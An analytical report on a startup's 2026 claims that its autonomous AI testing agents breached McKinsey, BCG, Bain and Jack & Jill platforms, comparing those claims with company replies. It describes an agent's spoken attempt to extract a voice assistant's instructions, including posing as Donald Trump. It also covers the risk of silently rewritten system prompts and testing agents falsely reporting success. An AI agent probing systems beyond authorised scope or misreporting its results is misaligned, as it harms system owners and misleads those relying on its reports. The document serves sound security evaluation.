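# Startup claims that AI agents have broken into company AI platforms: how they are checked and what counts as a breach

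## Penetration tests, AI agents and company AI platforms

In 2026 several security startups announced that their AI agents had broken into the AI systems of large companies. The best-known reports come from CodeWall, a London startup, and concern the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain and the recruitment company Jack & Jill. Security specialists disagree about how much such reports prove. They differ partly over the facts, but much of the disagreement arises because people use "penetration test", "hack" and "breach" for different events.

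### Testing by breaking in

A penetration test is an attempt, with the owner's agreement, to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US federal standards agency NIST issued in 2008, divides the work into four phases. During planning, the testers and the owner agree on the rules, and management approves the test. No testing takes place in this phase. During discovery, the testers collect information about the target, such as its addresses, services and software versions, and compare it with lists of known flaws, called vulnerabilities. During the attack phase, they try to exploit the suspected vulnerabilities to see which ones are real. A working use of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Success often reveals parts of the system that the testers could not see before, so they return to discovery.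 Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that rates each vulnerability and recommends repairs.

Most penetration tests look for several weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. The work is slow, and real attacks on live systems can damage them even when the testers are experienced, so the owner sets a scope, meaning the systems, times and actions it has authorised. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* that a thorough test usually costs $2,500 to $50,000 and that about 71% of projects are squeezed into a single week, which creates an opportunity for anyone who can automate the work. They also distinguish tests by what the testers know at the start. In a white-box test they have full information, including the source code; in a grey-box test they have partial knowledge, perhaps an ordinary user's account;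 and in a black-box test they have only what any outsider can reach. CodeWall's agents carry out black-box tests.

A vulnerability scan is cheaper and weaker than a penetration test. A program identifies the software on a system, looks it up in a database of known flaws and lists the matches. NIST stresses in its guide that a scanner checks only whether a flaw may exist, raises many false alarms, and misses dangers that arise only when several small flaws combine. A long scan report may therefore contain no usable way into the system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made the same distinction for AI products in its *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)*, published in November 2026. Under that standard, automated scanning that never validates a path of attack does not qualify as an autonomous penetration test.

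Outsiders also look for flaws uninvited, so many organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how they should report what they find. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order from the US cybersecurity agency to federal departments, is a good guide to what these policies contain. Each department must list the systems in scope, state which kinds of testing it allows, forbid researchers to pass on personal data they come across, and promise not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules, a promise usually called safe harbour. The policy must be open to the general public, not only to researchers the department has vetted. The directive does not bind private companies, which can write narrower policies or none.

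In a bug bounty, the organisation pays for valid findings of certain kinds, often through an outside platform, and may admit only selected researchers. CISA says a drawback is that payment can bring in more reports of lower quality.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes a 2020 memorandum that classes open disclosure programmes, bounties and penetration tests all as vulnerability disclosure. For judging a reported break-in, the practical difference between a penetration test and a disclosure programme matters more than the label. The customer of a penetration test agrees beforehand to who will do the testing and which systems they will test. A company with a disclosure policy makes a general offer to strangers, and may not learn of a particular test until the report arrives. The technology news site The Stack reported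 that CodeWall's test of McKinsey was unsolicited. Whether McKinsey's disclosure policy authorised the test is in dispute.

### The agent's loop

An autonomous testing agent uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a penetration test with little or no human direction. The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it instructions and access to tools such as a network scanner or a command line, runs the commands it writes, and feeds the output back to it. T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, call this cycle an observe-plan-act loop.

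On a web platform, the agent works roughly in a loop. It first maps the target to find which addresses answer, what software runs there and which functions anyone can reach. It then picks something that looks promising and sends it a request. The response may be data, a refusal, or an error message that reveals how the system works inside. The agent uses the response to choose its next step, perhaps varying the request or using access it has just gained to move to another part of the target. When it concludes that it has found something, it writes a report. Older automated tools could scan, and some could even work out likely routes of attack from a map of the network, but T Y and Nath point out that they depended on rules and databases that experts had prepared. A human analyst still had to interpret the results.

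People work in much the same cycle. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The university's IT staff knew about the test, and a researcher watched the agents throughout. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall with nine valid findings. ARTEMIS is a group of agents in which a supervisor keeps a task list and notes, up to eight sub-agents at a time each follow one lead, and a triage module checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before it is submitted. One reason for this arrangement is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, which *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) identifies as a basic constraint on these designs. ARTEMIS therefore works in sessions, summarising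 its progress at the end of each one and starting the next from the summary.

However, agents can do well without a complex design. Peng and colleagues ran 13 purpose-built open-source agents on one set of exercises, and two general coding assistants with short instructions outscored most of them.

The main concern with an agent's report is whether the agent interpreted the server's response correctly. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password. The login had failed and the server had returned the login page again, but with the status code for a successful request. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. Peng and colleagues found the same problem across the field. In their exercises, an agent proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. At least once, 8 of the 13 agents reported a string that was not the real one or stopped in the mistaken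 belief that they had finished. The problem persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 replaced the original model.

Products also differ in how much of the work they automate. The 2026 Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, defines four levels, from "assisted" to "autonomous", so a buyer can learn little from the word "agent" alone about how much people did.

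### Inside a company's AI platform

An enterprise AI platform is a company's internal or client-facing AI system. Staff use it through a chat window, but much of the system behind that window is ordinary software. McKinsey's platform, Lilli, is a useful example because an unusual amount is public about how it works. It dates from 2023, and CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that more than 70% of the firm uses it.

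When a consultant types a question, the chat page sends it to an API endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests from other programs. A large platform has many endpoints; CodeWall counted more than 200 for Lilli. The program behind the endpoint should check who is asking. It then searches a document store for relevant material. Companies prepare this store in advance by cutting their reports and slides into short passages and computing a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, so a search can find a relevant passage even if it shares no words with the question. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack in 2025 that Lilli searches by meaning and by keyword, reorders the results with a ranking model, filters them for relevance, and has a language model write an answer that cites the source documents. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented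 generation, or RAG. A database stores the user accounts and past conversations.

The model receives a system prompt along with the question and the passages. This prompt contains standing instructions on how to answer, what to cite and what to refuse, and users do not normally see it. CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* that any logged-in user could read an 18,621-character system prompt that included definitions of the database's structure.

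The platform has to supply the system prompt with each request, so it must store the text somewhere, and a row in the same database as everything else is an easy choice. Because the prompt governs the platform's behaviour, overwriting that row may be enough to change what the platform does, whereas changing conventional software means changing its code, which in a well-run company goes through review and leaves a version history. The Decoder, in *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, wrote that keeping prompts in a regular database lets a well-known flaw be used for silent manipulation. CodeWall reported that its agent could write to the database holding Lilli's prompts, and that an attacker might, for example, have skewed financial advice or removed the rules that protect confidential data. It did not report having changed any prompts.

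CodeWall also wrote that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) calls this too strong, since a company that audits its database or keeps versions of its configuration may well notice the change. The commentary still accepts that the risk is real and that many organisations have never planned for it.

### Four ordinary flaws

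The weaknesses in the published cases are mostly long-known web security flaws. Outpost24 argues in *How an AI Agent Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that the main risk is in what surrounds the model, such as credentials, interfaces, document stores and permissions. Outpost24 sells tests of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the published cases support its view.

Authentication checks who is making a request. Anyone who finds the address of an endpoint without it can use whatever the endpoint exposes. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an extreme case, an endpoint on the open internet that ran database queries for any visitor without requiring a login or key.

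SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. An SQL injection is possible when a program builds a query from user input without keeping the input separate from the command, so that crafted input can change the command. Depending on the permissions, the attacker can then read data, alter it or both. Programmers have known about the problem for decades, but it can be hard to spot. CodeWall says that the program at McKinsey handled the contents of each field safely but not the field names, and that a standard scanner did not detect the flaw.

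Access control between users can fail even when a system correctly identifies who is logged in. If the system doesn't check whether that person is allowed to see the record they request, one user can fetch another's data by referring to it directly. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

An attacker needs no special technique to find credentials in public code. A web page sends files of program code to the visitor's browser, and anyone can open them. If a developer has left a username and password in one of these files, as CodeWall says happened at Bain, any visitor can read them.

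An attacker gains most by combining such flaws. CodeWall says its agent used the SQL injection at McKinsey together with an IDOR to read individual employees' search histories.

### Tester, reporter and seller

The customer who receives an ordinary penetration test report can catch exaggeration, because they own the system and can check each finding. They have also paid for an accurate report. Startups that publish their break-ins are writing for readers who can't check the findings this way. CodeWall chose its targets with the help of its agent, ran the tests, wrote the accounts, and ended both the McKinsey and Bain posts with an invitation to book a call about its product. CodeWall (2026) also cited its findings at all three consulting firms in the October press release announcing $4 million of investment. None of this makes the findings false, but it does give the company a motive to choose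 the largest number and the most dramatic wording. The agents behind such reports also sometimes mistake failure for success.

Readers have little evidence to check the startup's account against. According to the commentary on the McKinsey case, CodeWall's post has no screenshots and doesn't show whether its figures count records the agent retrieved or only rows that a table was said to contain. The best evidence on that question is the target's logs, which record the requests that reached the system and what it returned, but they belong to the company, which has its own reputation to protect. McKinsey reported the conclusion of its forensic investigation in a short press statement, and the commentator, like almost everyone else who has written about the case, had no access to the underlying findings.

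## What CodeWall reported in 2026 and what the companies confirmed

CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026), the index to the startup's blog, lists four accounts of break-ins, dated from 9 March to 13 April. Each is long and full of figures and ends with a timeline, while the companies' replies are a few sentences long. McKinsey published its own statement. The replies from BCG and Bain come from other sites' summaries of Financial Times reporting, which give the substance but not the full wording.

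### McKinsey's Lilli

CodeWall says its agent started with a domain name and no login. On the open internet, it found documentation for Lilli's API describing more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 stored users' searches and had the SQL injection flaw in its handling of field names. The database's error messages repeated those names, which alerted the agent. It then sent fifteen rounds of altered requests, learning more about the hidden command from each error, until the server returned live data. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database, the one staff were using. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

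The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, who wrote *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but the timing less credible. In a blind injection, the attacker cannot see query results directly and has to work them out piece by piece, which is usually slow. Kiledjian accepts that the error messages may have sped up the attack, but he still thinks CodeWall's post has too little technical detail to support a claim of full read and write access in two hours and fifteen rounds.

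The press repeated the figures from this report most. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces. It also counted 3.68 million passages in the document store, 95 configurations covering 12 types of model, and 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages that had passed through outside AI services.

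A reader can't tell how CodeWall counted the files and accounts. The post lists 192,000 PDFs, 93,000 spreadsheets, 93,000 slide decks and 58,000 Word documents, which total 436,000 and leave 292,000 files without a description. CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, yet it puts McKinsey's workforce at a little over 43,000. Accounts of former employees could explain the difference. Neither gap shows that CodeWall made a mistake.

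CodeWall's wording leaves unclear how much of this data the agent read. Its caption for the figures is "Scale of data accessible without authentication", which describes data that an outsider could have read. At the end of the post, CodeWall says that it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, establish its scope and impact, and document the evidence. But the summary of the same report on its blog index includes the line "What it extracted was worse than we expected", and "extracted" suggests copying. The same uncertainty applies to the files. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the agent gained access to the names of hundreds of thousands of documents. CodeWall wrote that the names were sensitive in themselves and mentioned a direct download address "for anyone who knew where to look", but it did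 not report downloading any files.

CodeWall reported that Lilli's system prompts were in the database its agent could write to, and separately that it found 95 configurations. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, combined these claims into "95 writable system prompts" in a comment that The Stack quoted. CodeWall's post supports the idea that an intruder could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but it does not give the number of prompts or describe a harmless test write that would have shown that the write permission worked.

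McKinsey (2026) replied in a statement on 11 March. It said that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability related to Lilli, and that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm it did not name, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

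McKinsey therefore confirmed that a flaw existed, but it did not comment on CodeWall's counts, write access, or data about its own employees. The last omission matters because CodeWall says the agent saw an employee identifier and read individual employees' search histories. Both accounts can be true if those records held no client information.

The chat messages are harder to reconcile with the forensic finding. CodeWall says that staff used Lilli to discuss client engagements, finances and mergers, so anyone who read many of the messages would very probably have seen confidential client information. If the forensic finding is sound, the agent read few or none of the messages, and 46.5 million is the number the database held. CodeWall's own statement about minimal access fits that interpretation. However, the reliability of a "no evidence" finding depends on the logs, and McKinsey did not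 say what logs its investigators had.

Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, people at McKinsey saw the figures and did not insist on removing them. That is only weak support for the figures, because a company may choose not to dispute numbers it does not want to discuss. McKinsey's emailed reply to The Stack did not mention a review.

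Outside records of the case add little. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, presents CodeWall's account as an allegation and includes McKinsey's reply. The only report filed under it is CodeWall's own post.

### BCG's data warehouse

CodeWall turned to BCG next, reasoning that the large consulting firms were building similar products at the same time and would make similar mistakes. CodeWall says the agent started from the company's name and found thousands of BCG web addresses, most of which led to login pages. The agent then reached the portal of BCG X, a site for the firm's data and AI tools, where the API documentation was again public and described 372 endpoints. Most rejected the agent's requests, but the query endpoint needed no login. The agent did not need an injection, because the endpoint was built to run queries. CodeWall thinks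 BCG built it for its own analysts.

The endpoint connected to a data warehouse, a large database that analysts use for research. CodeWall says the warehouse held 3.17 trillion rows, or 131.2 terabytes. Most of the data described in the post is about other companies and their workers and was licensed from commercial suppliers. It includes 553 million job histories, 8.7 billion records of people joining and leaving companies, 12.8 billion records of employees' skills and 7.8 billion pay benchmarks. The post also lists 201 billion rows of workforce data for studying takeover targets, 3 billion purchase receipts, and figures on what individual companies spend on cloud computing.

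The datasets that CodeWall lists with a count add up to about 236 billion records, or roughly 7% of the total. The post does not describe the other 93%. The row count also overstates how many people are involved, because one person can have many rows. The records of joiners and leavers, for example, are monthly snapshots that go back years. The only AI system that CodeWall mentions finding in the warehouse is a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model researched and classified some 26,000 companies, so the warehouse was not much of an AI platform.

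CodeWall says that the endpoint also exposed more sensitive data about BCG's own staff: real names, login times, the pay of senior partners, and the identities of 399 people in GAMMA, BCG's data science division, matched to the client cases they worked on. It also says that the account behind the endpoint could write to the database, so an intruder could have altered pay figures or the data behind BCG's advice on mergers. CodeWall does not report altering anything.

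BCG declined to comment for the post, although CodeWall says the firm read several drafts over a week and that CodeWall incorporated its feedback. BCG did reply to the Financial Times, whose reporting is summarised in *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026) by Rankiteo, a company that rates other firms' cybersecurity. According to the summary, BCG confirmed that it had fixed the flaw within hours and said the flaw affected only an isolated data warehouse containing anonymised, public data. The summary dates the disclosure to October 2023, more than two years too early, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

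CodeWall's and BCG's accounts of the repair broadly agree. CodeWall says that BCG took up to 48 hours from the first notice, but fixed the vulnerability on the day it received the full evidence. Their accounts of the data differ. A supplier can assemble a licensed dataset from public sources such as online career profiles, so "licensed" and "public" may describe the same workforce records. A list of 399 named employees and their client cases is much harder to reconcile with a description of the data as anonymised and public. Either BCG's reply left those records out or CodeWall misdescribed them, and neither has published anything that would show which.

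### Bain's Pyxis

The third report on a consulting firm concerns Pyxis, which Bain uses in part of its private equity practice to assess companies before an investment. According to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, the Pyxis chatbot helps users analyse billions of consumer transactions from an outside supplier.

CodeWall says that the agent logged in within 18 minutes, using the credentials left in the website's public code, but does not say how long the agent then took to reach the database. The account could open a dashboard, some reports and the chatbot, which showed little of interest. The agent then found an endpoint that accepted database queries and leaked the results through its error messages. The account behind that endpoint had hundreds of permissions and could read and write 11 databases.

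CodeWall counted 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, with pseudonymous user IDs, zip codes, income bands, merchants and order totals. It also counted 9,989 chatbot conversations, some involving staff of Bain's clients, including consumer food brands asking about their competitors. The post quotes three of these questions with the company names blacked out and includes a screenshot of the Pyxis dashboard. The McKinsey post had nothing comparable. The quotes and screenshot are good evidence that CodeWall logged in and read at least a few of the conversations, though they don't show that it read all 9,989.

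The longest part of the post describes what an intruder could have done next. The activity log held 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year and stored next to an employee's email address, and anyone with a token could have posed as that employee on the platform. Another interface let a logged-in user create new accounts, so an intruder could have kept access after Bain changed the leaked password. CodeWall also describes ways to export data in bulk and to copy the whole production database. It says its agent mapped these routes to establish the scope and impact of the flaws, and does not report using a stolen token, creating an account at Bain or copying the database.

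Bain accepted that there had been a problem but disagreed with CodeWall about the nature of the platform and the size of the problem, according to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, another summary of the Financial Times report. Bain said it investigated immediately, brought in outside specialists, resolved the issue quickly and added further protections. It also argued, according to Rankiteo, that Pyxis runs separately from Bain's core client systems and does not store proprietary data. CodeWall agrees that Bain acted quickly, and says the firm replaced the leaked credentials within 24 hours of being told and later fixed everything else.

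Bain's reply addresses only part of the claim. The transactions came from a supplier and, by CodeWall's own account, no longer carried people's names, so Bain may well be right that they were not proprietary to it or its clients. But CodeWall also reports databases that Bain had built for named retailers, airlines and restaurant chains, as well as the chat logs. A food company would learn a good deal from what its rivals had asked about it. The dispute over scale may therefore depend partly on whether a client's questions count as proprietary data. Nothing in the summaries suggests that Bain denied that the conversations existed.

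### Jack & Jill

CodeWall published its report on Jack & Jill, a London recruitment startup, on 10 March, the day after the McKinsey post. The company has two AI voice agents, "Jack" for job seekers and "Jill" for employers. Candidates and companies log in by different routes, which is meant to keep candidates out of company accounts.

CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes four individually minor flaws that together let an outsider join an existing company's account as an administrator. A tool for improving CVs would fetch pages from the platform's internal services, which gave the agent the API documentation and the login system's settings. Those settings showed that a developer test mode was still running on the live site, so the agent could log in under an email address without proving that it controlled the address. The step that grants administrator rights over a company did not check whether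 the user had come through the company login. The platform also assigned users to companies by the domain in their email address without checking that they belonged there.

CodeWall demonstrated the attack on its own account. Its agent signed up with an email address at CodeWall's domain, and the platform added it to CodeWall's existing company profile, which already had three users. The agent could then see colleagues' names and email addresses, read CodeWall's signed contract with Jack & Jill and edit job adverts. This is a sound way to prove such a flaw because the tester exposes only its own data. CodeWall says the same steps would have worked against any company on the platform, including clients such as Anthropic and Stripe. It did not test this, but the inference is reasonable if the four flaws were as it describes them.

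CodeWall's report opens by saying that the agent combined the four flaws "within an hour", but the timeline at the end has the assessment beginning on 28 February and the takeover confirmed on 5 March. The hour may refer to the agent's running time or to a single session, but CodeWall does not explain. It rated the combined flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual scale of severity.

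The agent also used synthetic speech to hold a spoken conversation of 28 exchanges with Jack, in which it tried to make Jack reveal its instructions. Jack refused, which CodeWall credits to the startup's safeguards. When the agent posed as Donald Trump and said he had bought the company, Jack called this "an interesting turn of events" and referred him to the humans in charge. CodeWall overstates this reply when it says Jack accepted the purchase as real.

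CodeWall says it wrote to the company's chief executive, that a fix followed within an hour, and that it verified the fix. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, published in March, noted that every detail came from CodeWall and that no independent verification had appeared.

### The claims and the replies compared

The table sets the main claims against the replies. BCG's and Bain's positions are second-hand.

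| Target | CodeWall's main claims | Confirmed by the company | Disputed by the company | Resting on CodeWall's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (Lilli) | Read and write access to the live database in two hours; 46.5 million messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 accounts; writable system prompts | A vulnerability related to Lilli; a fix within hours | None of the figures; McKinsey says it found no evidence of access to client data | The counts, the write access, the two hours, the reading of search histories |
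| BCG (data warehouse) | An open query endpoint; 3.17 trillion rows, 131.2 terabytes; write access; named staff | A flaw affecting a data warehouse; a fix within hours | The kind of data: BCG calls it anonymised and public, in an isolated warehouse | The counts, the write access, the staff records |
| Bain (Pyxis) | A login within 18 minutes; 159 billion rows; 9,989 AI conversations; write access to 11 databases | A problem with Pyxis; a quick fix with outside help | The description of the platform and the scale of the problem | The counts, the write access, the login tokens, the route to new accounts |
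| Jack & Jill | Administrator control of any company's account, through four flaws, within an hour | Nothing, as of The Decoder's March article | Nothing, as of The Decoder's March article | Everything, including the fix |

The three consulting firms had good reason to deny a flaw that did not exist, so their admissions are strong evidence that CodeWall found real flaws at all three. Their objections are weaker evidence, because a company gains from making an incident look small and none of them published material to support its version. CodeWall's counts have the same problem. Even so, in the summaries, Bain and BCG disputed what the data was and how much it mattered, but did not reject any particular number.

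### How CodeWall used the results

When CodeWall published the four posts, its product was in early preview and it was looking for "design partners" among large companies. By October it had raised $4 million in early investment, led by Osney Capital. The press release on the funding, CodeWall's *Autonomous attack agents bring continuous, controlled adversarial testing to enterprise security* (2026), covers the consulting cases in two sentences. The first says that CodeWall's agents "identified vulnerabilities across platforms" belonging to the three firms, a modest claim that all three have in effect confirmed. The second says that the research included gaining read and write access to the production database of McKinsey's Lilli within two hours.

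CodeWall's release leaves out the row counts, the Jack & Jill case, and McKinsey's forensic finding that there was no evidence of access to client data. An investor or customer who reads only the release learns about the write access and the speed, neither of which McKinsey has confirmed.

Press coverage of the launch was even less precise. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, which summarises another outlet's story, says that the agents gained unauthorised access to McKinsey's database and exposed data at BCG and Bain. It adds that all the firms quickly addressed the flaws but doesn't mention Bain's or BCG's objections. Some of the first reports had been similarly imprecise. FStech's March article opened by saying that hackers had accessed millions of McKinsey's messages and that McKinsey was still fixing the system, although McKinsey's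 own statement described the repair as finished.

The release also named a paying customer, Axos Financial, whose chief information security officer said that CodeWall was helping it test its applications more often. In November, CodeWall (2026) announced that it had appointed Peter Spellward, formerly of the cloud security company Orca Security, as chief technology officer. That announcement cites CodeWall's work for banks and financial technology firms and does not mention the consulting cases.

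Other security companies also advertise with flaws that their AI has found. Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis* (2026) describes a tool that reads a program's source code instead of attacking a running system. Theori launched it with a report on a severe flaw in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Theori says the flaw had gone unnoticed for more than two decades and could let an attacker steal data and inject code. PostgreSQL is open source, so other specialists can install an affected version and test the claim. Outsiders cannot test the claims about Lilli and Pyxis this way, because those systems are private and their owners have since repaired them.

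## Three views of what such a report proves

People who cannot rerun CodeWall's tests have had to decide how far a confirmed flaw supports the rest of its account. Startups that sell autonomous testing argue that breaking into a live system is better evidence than any laboratory score, once the owner has confirmed and fixed the flaw. The target companies and many security practitioners accept that the flaw existed but doubt much of the rest of the account. The people who write standards for automated testing ask what conditions the agent worked under and whether anyone else can check its findings.

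### The startups: a live system is the best test

CodeWall first points to earlier tests that missed the flaws. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and CodeWall says McKinsey's internal scanners found nothing wrong in that time. Price told The Stack that McKinsey tests its systems rigorously and that outside penetration testers had also missed the flaw. In its post on Bain, CodeWall extends the argument to all three consulting firms. It says that conventional tests follow a checklist within a two-week window and produce a PDF, and that such tests caught none of these flaws.

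The McKinsey flaw is a good example of what a checklist can miss. Programmers can keep the contents of a field separate from the database command, but not table and column names, because these are part of the command. A program that takes such names from the user has to check them another way. Kiledjian, who criticises much of CodeWall's post, also thinks many assessments could have missed the flaw, because most testing tools concentrate on the contents of fields rather than their names.

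The result at Bain adds some weight. After finding weaknesses at McKinsey and BCG, CodeWall guessed that Bain would have similar ones, and it did. Three firms are a small sample, but they are all of the "Big Three" strategy consultancies, so the published results leave out no member of that group. CodeWall did not mention in its Bain post how many other companies the agent tried without success.

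Startups also have good reason to distrust laboratory scores. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one study in which agents scored an average of 0.41 per stage of a full penetration test but completed the whole test unaided less than 6% of the time. In another study, which added networks of several machines and web application firewalls that filter out suspicious requests, no agent completed any task that required getting past a firewall. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Evan Peña, co-founder of the security startup Armadin, says his team had to stop its agent from constantly hunting for flags, the hidden strings used in exercises, because on a real network "you're going to find a database".

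*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that exercises with a single goal can favour agents that later fail silently on realistic targets, and can lead buyers to discard capable ones. A break-in at a real company avoids that problem, because nobody planted the flaw and the agent had to find the one weak endpoint among hundreds. Investors find the idea attractive. Fortune (2026) reported in March that RunSybil, whose agent continuously attacks customers' live applications without human involvement, had raised $40 million.

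Finally, the startups argue that the problem is urgent. Price argued in CodeWall's October press release that companies shouldn't have to wait for a real attacker to learn where they are weak. Criminals follow no standard and don't stop at the minimum needed to prove a flaw. On this view, 46.5 million messages is the right figure to publish even if the agent opened only a handful, since a thief with the same access could have taken them all.

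One objection is that the break-ins are better evidence of weak targets than of a strong agent. BCG's endpoint required no login. Bain's password was in a public file, and CodeWall itself wrote that any scanner could have flagged it. CodeWall also wrote that the three firms "almost certainly" run regular penetration tests, but it was guessing about what those tests covered. The two-year figure for McKinsey is also uncertain. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, who claimed inside knowledge, wrote that at least a year earlier staff could reach Lilli only through the company's private network. Nobody has corroborated the comment, but if it is right, outside testers may have had much less than two years to find the open endpoint.

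The startups can reply that an owner has little reason to care how difficult a flaw was to find. The firms' existing testing had not removed these flaws, and the firms closed them after CodeWall's reports. That reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the posts. It shows that an agent can find serious flaws that rich companies leave open, not that a good human tester, or at Bain a cheap scanner, would have missed them.

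### The sceptics: a real flaw does not confirm the story

Kiledjian published his critique the day after CodeWall's McKinsey post. He thinks McKinsey's quick repair supports CodeWall's finding, but he disputes the conclusions CodeWall drew from that finding. His main complaint is that the post doesn't distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it read, and data it took away. A reader who misses the difference between the first two will think that either CodeWall or McKinsey is lying.

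He also objects that the figures come without proof. Besides screenshots, the post lacks anything that shows the limits of the permissions CodeWall had gained. It also lacks hashes, the digital fingerprints that let someone check later that a captured file has not changed. His doubt about the "no log trail" claim holds up. CodeWall reasoned that no file on the server changes and no program behaves oddly, but Lilli's database may have kept its own record of changes. That depends on McKinsey's configuration, which an outsider would struggle to know.

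How CodeWall wrote the post is another reason for caution. Its founder said on Hacker News that a language model wrote most of the factual content from the agent's findings, while he wrote the opening and closing summary. Agents sometimes report successes that did not happen, so it matters how carefully a person checked the figures before publication. McKinsey proofread the post, but this is a limited safeguard because Price did not say what its team checked.

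Loosely worded claims also become more definite as other people repeat them. CodeWall's caption described the messages as "accessible". DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), published in April, says the agent accessed them, though it also cites Kiledjian. By August the consulting firm Milliman (2026) was telling its readers that an agent had "fully compromised" the platform and exposed 46.5 million messages and 95 system prompts. The passage doesn't attribute these claims to CodeWall or mention McKinsey's forensic finding.

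The target companies make a simpler version of the same argument. They hold the logs and have paid outside specialists to investigate. What matters to their clients is whether anyone took client data. McKinsey says it found no evidence that anyone did, so by that measure the episode was a useful bug report.

Defenders of CodeWall can object that the sceptics want proof no responsible researcher could publish. The messages belong to McKinsey's staff and clients, and the exact requests would help anyone attacking a similar system. The Decoder reported Kiledjian's doubts but concluded that they left the core finding intact. The objection is fair about the requests, and Kiledjian probably asks too much when he counts their absence against CodeWall. It is much weaker about the figures, because CodeWall could have said in one sentence whether 46.5 million was the size of a table or the number of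 records the agent retrieved. Its later Bain post included a screenshot and redacted chat questions, which shows that it could publish evidence without exposing anyone.

### Whether this was an "AI hack"

Part of the disagreement is over what "AI hack" means. It can mean that an AI did the hacking, that the target was an AI system, or that the attacker tricked the model itself. Many technical readers expected the last. On Hacker News, the software developer Simon Willison called the McKinsey case a "run-of-the-mill SQL injection" and said he was a bit disappointed, because he had hoped for a famous example of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads.

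Kiledjian agrees about the entry route. He calls the case a conventional application security (AppSec) failure on a platform that happens to run AI, and thinks the phrase "AI platform hack" is effective marketing. Rajat Rai, the Dream11 security director, wrote that these were "classic AppSec failures". Michael D'Angelo, chief technology officer of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the AI affected only how far the damage could spread.

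All three see something unusual in that spread. D'Angelo describes two ways, besides the rewriting of prompts, that a flaw in the surrounding software can affect a model's answers. An intruder who edits the labels on stored documents may change which passages the model retrieves. A permissions flaw may also cause the assistant to include one employee's history in an ordinary-looking answer to another. Nobody has to trick the model, because it processes whatever instructions and documents the system supplies.

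Rai goes further and says that traditional security frameworks have no category for this risk. He exaggerates, since security specialists have long treated unauthorised changes to data as a loss of integrity, but he is right that this kind of change is harder to notice. An accountant can find an altered account balance by comparing it with other records, but if someone alters a prompt so that an assistant plays down a certain risk, thousands of answers may shift slightly while each one still looks reasonable.

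CodeWall disagrees with its critics here less than the headlines suggest. In its post, it calls SQL injection one of the oldest kinds of bug and concludes that companies should guard prompts like their most valuable assets. Kiledjian gives the same advice, and recommends keeping versions of prompts and monitoring them for changes. D'Angelo adds that companies should look for public addresses that bypass the login and queries that accept field names from users.

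The other reports also fit the ordinary reading. BCG's warehouse was barely an AI platform. At Bain, CodeWall says that the flaw also gave access to eight language models that could run on production data, but the agent got in with a leaked password. The agent attacked a model directly only at Jack & Jill, where the model did not reveal its instructions. So none of the four reports describes an intruder who got in by tricking a model.

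Another question is in what sense an AI did the hacking. A Hacker News reader objected to the headline "AI Agent Hacks McKinsey", arguing that a group of testers had used the agent, and a moderator restored CodeWall's own title, "How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform".

### The assessors: a result counts for the conditions it came from

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its APAS standard because, in its view, buyers and auditors can't reliably tell a limited, checkable claim about an autonomous test from marketing. The standard is meant to settle whether someone can rely on a test result, for what purpose and within what limits. Under it, a result holds only for the conditions the tester declared, including what the agent knew at the start, what access it had and how much people helped. A finding counts as confirmed only after an evaluator has checked it without relying on the agent's own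 account.

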